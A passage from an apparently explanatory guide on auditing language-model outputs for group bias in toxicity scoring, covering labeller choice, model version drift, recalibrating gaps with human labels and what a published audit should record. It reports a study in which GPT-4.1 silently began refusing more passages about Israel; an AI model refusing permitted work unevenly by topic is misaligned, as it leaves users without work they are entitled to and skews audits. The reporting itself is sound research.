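| Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Yes, by saving the model and prompt | The auditor's, in the prompt | Unreliable at detecting bias against particular groups |
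| OpenAI's moderation service | Only while OpenAI offers the dated version | 13 fixed categories, none called toxicity | OpenAI warns of bias but gives no error rates by group |
| Language-model judges | Yes if downloadable, temporarily if hosted | The auditor's, in the prompt | Different for each model, such as over-flagging "you" |

Auditors using Detoxify should record where the model file came from as well as the model's name, because Unitary once warned that the copies on the model-sharing site Hugging Face gave different results from its own library. Detoxify also tends to flag swearing regardless of intent, even when writers are joking about themselves. Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* evaluates the "unbiased" version by combining overall AUC with the group AUCs described earlier, which can miss unequal false-positive rates.

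**Guard models** are language models that developers have trained to check text against a safety policy. The auditor can supply the definition to apply, which is an advantage over Perspective, but changing the prompt changes the labeller. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) concludes that guard models aren't good enough to detect social bias without further work. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026), which compares moderation on the social network Bluesky, attributes different patterns of error to different category definitions and review criteria. An auditor should therefore give the model the same definition and examples as the human readers.

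Hartmann and colleagues criticise OpenAI for offering its moderation model under a single name, omni-moderation-latest, when the model behind that name may change. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page also lists a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, and auditors should request that one. In *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024), OpenAI said it had calibrated the scores to reflect the likelihood of a match. But its current guide, *Moderation*, warns that continuous upgrades may require recalibration.

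The service's overall flag is a poor measure of hostility, because one of its 13 categories covers any depiction of death, violence or injury. In the earlier example, accurate reports about the war in Syria could raise the flagged rate for Syrians. The hate and harassment categories are more suitable. OpenAI also warns that a refusal that discusses harmful content can trigger a flag.

In *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the model may be biased towards some demographic attributes. The document's evaluations date from the model's release in September 2024.

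Other hosted services can be much worse. In *Lost in Moderation*, Google's text moderation service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although half were harmless. On a balanced sample of Civil Comments, the false-positive rate was 3.3% for Perspective, 17.1% for OpenAI's service and 58.4% for Google's. These tests took place in 2024, before OpenAI released its current moderation model.

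A hosted language model used as a judge can be withdrawn, just as Perspective will be. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and the remaining dated versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. Several of the audits described earlier used GPT-4o as a judge, so most users will soon be unable to repeat them exactly. OpenAI gave only three months' notice of the GPT-4o shutdown, although its policy is normally to give at least six months for generally available models.

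Some model names also point to a model that changes. OpenAI updated the model behind "chat-latest" on 7 October 2026 and says it will keep doing so regularly. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tracked such changes in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* by asking models every two weeks to repeat the same Wikipedia passages. GPT-4.1 refused substantially more passages about Israel in August 2025, without any announcement. This finding concerns refusals rather than toxicity labels, but a judge that started refusing texts about one group would leave those texts unlabeled in an audit.

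For a new audit, a downloadable language model with a saved prompt is probably the best default, because the auditor can control the model version and the definition of toxicity or sentiment. The auditor still needs to check its scores against human labels for each group. Detoxify takes less compute to run and is useful for comparison with older work.

### Changing the labeller

The safest way to preserve a comparison over time is to keep the model outputs and the human labels, not just the scores. An auditor can then change labellers as follows:

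1. Take one fixed set of outputs about each group that people have labelled, drawn with known probabilities. Include outputs from the old and new models.
2. Score the whole set with both labellers. If the old labeller no longer exists, use its stored scores for these texts.
3. Compare the false-positive and true-positive rates for each group, with intervals.
4. Score all the stored outputs of both models with the new labeller.
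5. Estimate each model's gap again with the human labels, for instance by PPI++ within each group.

Converting old results with the same factor for both groups preserves any false gap the old labeller created between them. Suppose 2% of outputs about each group are toxic, and the new labeller catches 80% of toxic text and wrongly flags 1% of harmless text for both groups. It then flags 2.58% of outputs about each group. The old labeller flagged 2.58% for group A and 5.52% for group B, an average of 4.05%, so an auditor might multiply both old rates by 2.58 / 4.05, or 0.64. The converted rates would be 1.6% and 3.5%, and group B's would still be 2.1 times group A's. Converting individual scores with one curve for both groups has the same weakness, since a harmless text about group B and a toxic one about group A may have the same old score and would then get the same converted score.

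Gaps corrected by PPI++ don't need conversion, because they estimate the human-labelled gap whichever labeller supplies the scores. A large difference between two labellers' corrected gaps suggests a mistake in the sampling or the calculation.

This works only if the human standard stays the same. People's views of what is offensive change, and new readers may be stricter than old ones. When an auditor adds new human labels, the new readers should also label a random part of the old set without seeing the earlier labels. If the old and new readers' rates differ on that part, one group should label samples from both models.

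If nobody kept the old outputs, the auditor should report the old and new gaps separately and not describe the difference as a trend.

### What a published audit should record

The entries below continue the earlier example, in which people read 1,500 outputs per group. The labeller and dates are invented.

| Record | Example | What a reader can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Full instructions to the human readers | Whether "toxic" includes swearing, insults or reports of violence |
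| Labeller version or prompt | Detoxify "unbiased", with the file's source and checksum | Whether a later audit used the same labeller |
| Date of scoring | 3 to 5 December 2026, in random order | Whether an update changed the scores |
| Threshold | 0.5, chosen before comparing groups | Whether the gap depends on a convenient cut-off |
| Text scored | Continuation only, in full | Whether the prompt caused the flag, or the labeller ignored part of the answer |
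| Error rates for each group | False positives: A 1.0% (0.6% to 1.6%), B 4.4% (3.4% to 5.5%). True positives: A 81% (63% to 92%), B 81% (65% to 90%) | Whether labelling errors could explain the gap |
| Sampling probabilities | 15% for every output | Whether the human-labelled sample represents all the outputs |
| Adjudication rule | Majority of three readers, no expert review | Whose judgement decided disputed texts, and whether shared mistakes went unchecked |
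| Uncorrected and corrected gaps | 2.9 points, and 0.3 (−0.5 to 1.0) by PPI++ | How much the correction changed the result |

Auditors can easily overlook how much of each text the classifier scores. According to research that Hartmann and colleagues cite, Perspective used only the first 501 characters of each input, and its published documentation omits this limit. An auditor who submitted a chatbot's full answer could have received a score for only its opening paragraph. This can distort a comparison between groups in the same way as Alam's 250-character rule.

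Where privacy and licences allow, auditors should also publish the outputs, individual human labels, scores and code. Others can then recalculate the error rates or replace the labeller.
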